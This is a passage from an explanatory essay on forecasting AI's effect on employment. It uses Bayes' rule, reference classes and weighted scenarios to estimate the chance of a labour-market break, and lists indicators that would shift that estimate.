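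A constant yearly chance of a break is a simplification. The arrival of a powerful new technology should make a break more likely than in an ordinary year, and the history of factory electrification suggests that the chance may be low at first and higher a decade or two later.

Asking the same question at several horizons helps forecasters avoid ignoring the horizon. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a forecasting test, uses eight horizons for each of its questions about statistics, from seven days to ten years. Someone who does the same with a question about jobs will notice if the chance they give to a break hardly rises between one year and ten.

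### Updating on quiet data

The remaining possibility is that a break is already under way. American unemployment is low, layoffs are rare and, as Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, put it in September, the labour market is "broadly in balance". A forecaster should lower the probability of a break because of this, but by how much depends on how likely such quiet would be if a break had begun. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

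chance of a break after seeing the data = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the starting chance of a break multiplied by the chance of seeing these data if there is one, and *B* is the starting chance of no break multiplied by the chance of seeing these data if there isn't.

This example uses illustrative inputs and starts with a 30% chance that AI has begun to cause a break. With no break, national data might look this quiet 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for an unrelated recession. With a slow break, the data might look this quiet 80% of the time, since Esposito and Zhang's model suggests that gradual adoption would cause a dip in hours too small to see. Then *A* is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 and *B* is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, so the chance of a break falls from 30% to 27%.

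A fast break would have been much easier to notice. If a fast break would look this quiet only 30% of the time, *A* is 0.09 and the chance of such a break falls from 30% to 12%.

Most forecasters would consider both kinds of break. The next calculation splits the 30% chance into 20% for a slow break and 10% for a fast one.

| Possibility | Starting chance (%) | Chance of data this quiet (%) | Product (%) | Updated chance (%) |
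|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 70 | 95 | 66.5 | 78 |
| Slow break | 20 | 80 | 16.0 | 19 |
| Fast break | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 4 |

Stable data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI is already transforming the labour market quickly, but very weak evidence against a slow transformation. People who cite low unemployment against both are overstating what it shows.

In the slow-break calculation, the 80% should describe the whole period since the technology arrived, and the forecaster should recalculate from the original 30% as that period gets longer. Repeating the calculation after every monthly jobs report would lower the chance from 30% to about 5% within a year, but it would count much of the same evidence again. One calm month makes the next calm month likely whether or not a break has begun, so the second report adds little.

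### Where the starting probability comes from

The result of that calculation depended mostly on the 30%, which depends on the reference class. Three classes are plausible, and each gives a different starting point. The numbers in the table are again illustrative.

| Reference class | Starting chance (%) | After quiet data, slow break (%) | After quiet data, fast break (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new technologies that attracted excitement | 5 | 4 | 2 |
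| Temporary shocks | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| General-purpose technologies | 50 | 46 | 24 |

Most technologies that made headlines did not change the trend of national employment or productivity, so the widest reference class gives a low probability of a break. That class is probably too wide, because it includes many products that did one thing, whereas AI already does a little of almost every kind of desk work.

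General-purpose technologies have a base rate near 100% for eventually changing work, partly because historians include only technologies that transformed the economy, such as electricity and computing. The class is also very small, and its members took more than a decade to have large effects, so 50% is a generous estimate of the chance that a break has already begun after four years.

Temporary shocks are a good reference class for a hiring freeze ordered by a nervous board, but not for AI itself, which isn't going away.

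A forecaster can combine several classes. Giving 30% weight to all technologies, 20% to temporary shocks and 50% to general-purpose technologies produces a starting chance of 28.5%, close to the 30% used above. Most of that chance comes from general-purpose technologies, so an argument for a much lower or higher number should focus on how well AI fits that class or how quickly those technologies changed the quantity in question.

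For some quantities, such as productivity, forecasters have a better starting point than any of these. They can begin from the 21% and 57% that the San Francisco Fed estimated from the data, though those figures cover high growth from any cause.

### Putting the pieces together

For the invented occupation, suppose there is a 27% chance that a break is already under way and, if not, a 3% chance each year that one will start. Over ten years there are three cases: a break is already under way, one starts later, or none occurs. Assume a later break starts halfway through the ten years.

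| Case | Chance (%) | Workers in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Break already under way | 27 | 71,500 |
| Break starts later | 19 | 88,900 |
| No break | 54 | 110,500 |
| Weighted average | | about 96,000 |

The average is 13% below the continuity forecast, even though continuity is still the most likely single case. A forecaster who has to give one number should therefore find out how it will be used. A training college owner deciding how many places to offer over many years might want the average, while someone betting on whether the occupation will grow should look at the 54%.

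Over two years, the same inputs give a very different answer. The average is about 99,500 workers, only 2% below the continuity forecast of 102,000. A two-year forecast is close to the status quo whatever the forecaster believes about AI, so its success is almost no evidence of who is right over ten years.

The average of 96,000 also matches none of the three cases. Publishing the table is more honest than publishing the average, because readers who disagree with the 27% can change it.

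### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that nobody measured the 30%, the 80% or the 95%. The formula can give almost any answer if the inputs change, and the decimal points make a guess look more precise than it is.

The method can't create knowledge, but a forecaster who writes "a major break is unlikely" makes the same guesses without stating them. Lee makes a related point in answer to people who think that forecasting AI's effects is unnecessary because markets will adjust. Firms choosing whether to invest and workers choosing whether to retrain already act on expectations, so without careful forecasts they would be left with sensational ones.

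Writing the numbers down also lets a forecaster see which guesses matter. In the slow-break calculation, the starting chance is the one worth debating, because raising it from 30% to 50% moves the answer from 27% to 46%. Lowering the 80% to 60% moves the answer from 27% to 21%, and lowering the 95% to 90% moves it only to 28%.

Pesaran and colleagues did the same kind of check on their interest rate model by trying many different starting assumptions. The results barely changed, except when they altered the assumption that limits how much the patterns before and after a break can differ. The assumed size of a break mattered in much the same way in the participation forecasts for 2050.

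A more damaging criticism is that a "slow break" can fit any data. If quiet data are nearly as likely with a slow break as without one, they will hardly count against it, however long the quiet lasts. Forecasters can address this by setting a timetable now. For example, they might say that a slow break would look this quiet 80% of the time after four years, 50% after eight and 15% after fifteen, which is about how long the personal computer took to produce a boom. If they start from a 30% chance of a break and, for simplicity, keep the chance of quiet data without one at 95%, their estimate would be 27% now, 18% if the data are still this quiet in late 2030, and 6% if they are still this quiet in late 2037.

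Scoring forecasts also helps, though slowly. Lee recommends doing this repeatedly at several horizons, using rules such as the Brier score that penalize confident mistakes. A long-term forecaster can make short-term predictions that follow from the same beliefs, such as what share of workers will use AI every day next year. Getting these right won't prove the twenty-five-year forecast, but several bad misses would be a good reason to doubt it.

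### Signs that should shift the weight

A forecaster should decide in advance which observations would raise or lower the probability of a break. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, did this for a much bigger break, in which AI would make growth accelerate sharply. The indicators include faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of capital that consists of computers and software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows these indicators and applies fixed rules to each one. It uses several so that no single series decides the result.

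Forecasts of ordinary jobs need a wider list.

| What to watch | More weight on a break if | More weight on reversion if |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | The shortfall spreads to older workers | The shortfall shrinks as interest rates come down |
| Exposed occupations after the next recession | Orders return but the jobs don't | Employment climbs back to its earlier trend |
| Productivity | Total factor productivity speeds up as well as output per hour | Output per hour slips back to growing by about 1.5% a year |
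| Use of AI at work | Daily use and hours of use rise steadily | Use stays flat while the models improve |
| Firms' own reports | Many executives start reporting effects on jobs | Nearly all keep reporting none |
| Income | Capital's share rises, especially for computing | The shares stay near their recent level |
| Companies that replaced staff with AI | They keep up output and quality with fewer people | They rehire for the same jobs |
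| Total employment | Older firms shed jobs in exposed industries and new firms don't make up the loss | New firms and new occupations hire as many people as older ones lose |

We already have data on some of these signs, including use. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13% of working-age adults use AI every day, far below the share of workers who use it for their jobs at all. The daily figure matters more because people can try a tool once without changing how they work.

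According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics argued that AI was making a large contribution to productivity because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell. This is only slight evidence for a break, because it covers a single quarter in the industry most likely to adopt AI first, and that industry had hired too many people during the pandemic.

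The sign in the second row is probably the most informative, because routine jobs have tended to disappear in recessions and stay gone. It may take a while to arrive. The economist James Hamilton keeps an index of the probability that the American economy is in recession, and in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) it stood at 3.5% for the second quarter. (Hamilton waits an extra quarter for data before giving a reading, even though a recession is far easier to spot than a change in trend.)

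Bayes' rule also shows how much new evidence should change the weight on a break. Suppose that jobs in exposed occupations fail to return after the next recession, and that the chance of this is 70% with a break and 35% without one. The chance without a break is not lower because routine jobs have failed to return before. The evidence is then twice as likely with a break, so a forecaster at 27% should move to 42%. If it were equally likely either way, the forecaster should stay at 27%, even if the job losses made headlines.

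A jump in the national unemployment rate to 6% should change the weight on a break very little on its own, because an ordinary recession would cause it too.

Several signs of a break can also share a cause. If young programmers struggle to find work, software firms report fewer staff and output per worker in the sector rises, all three may follow from the same round of cuts. Suppose each sign is twice as likely if there is a break as if there isn't. A forecaster who starts with a 27% probability of a break would reach 75% by counting the signs as three independent pieces of evidence, but only about 42% by counting them as one. The right answer is somewhere between.
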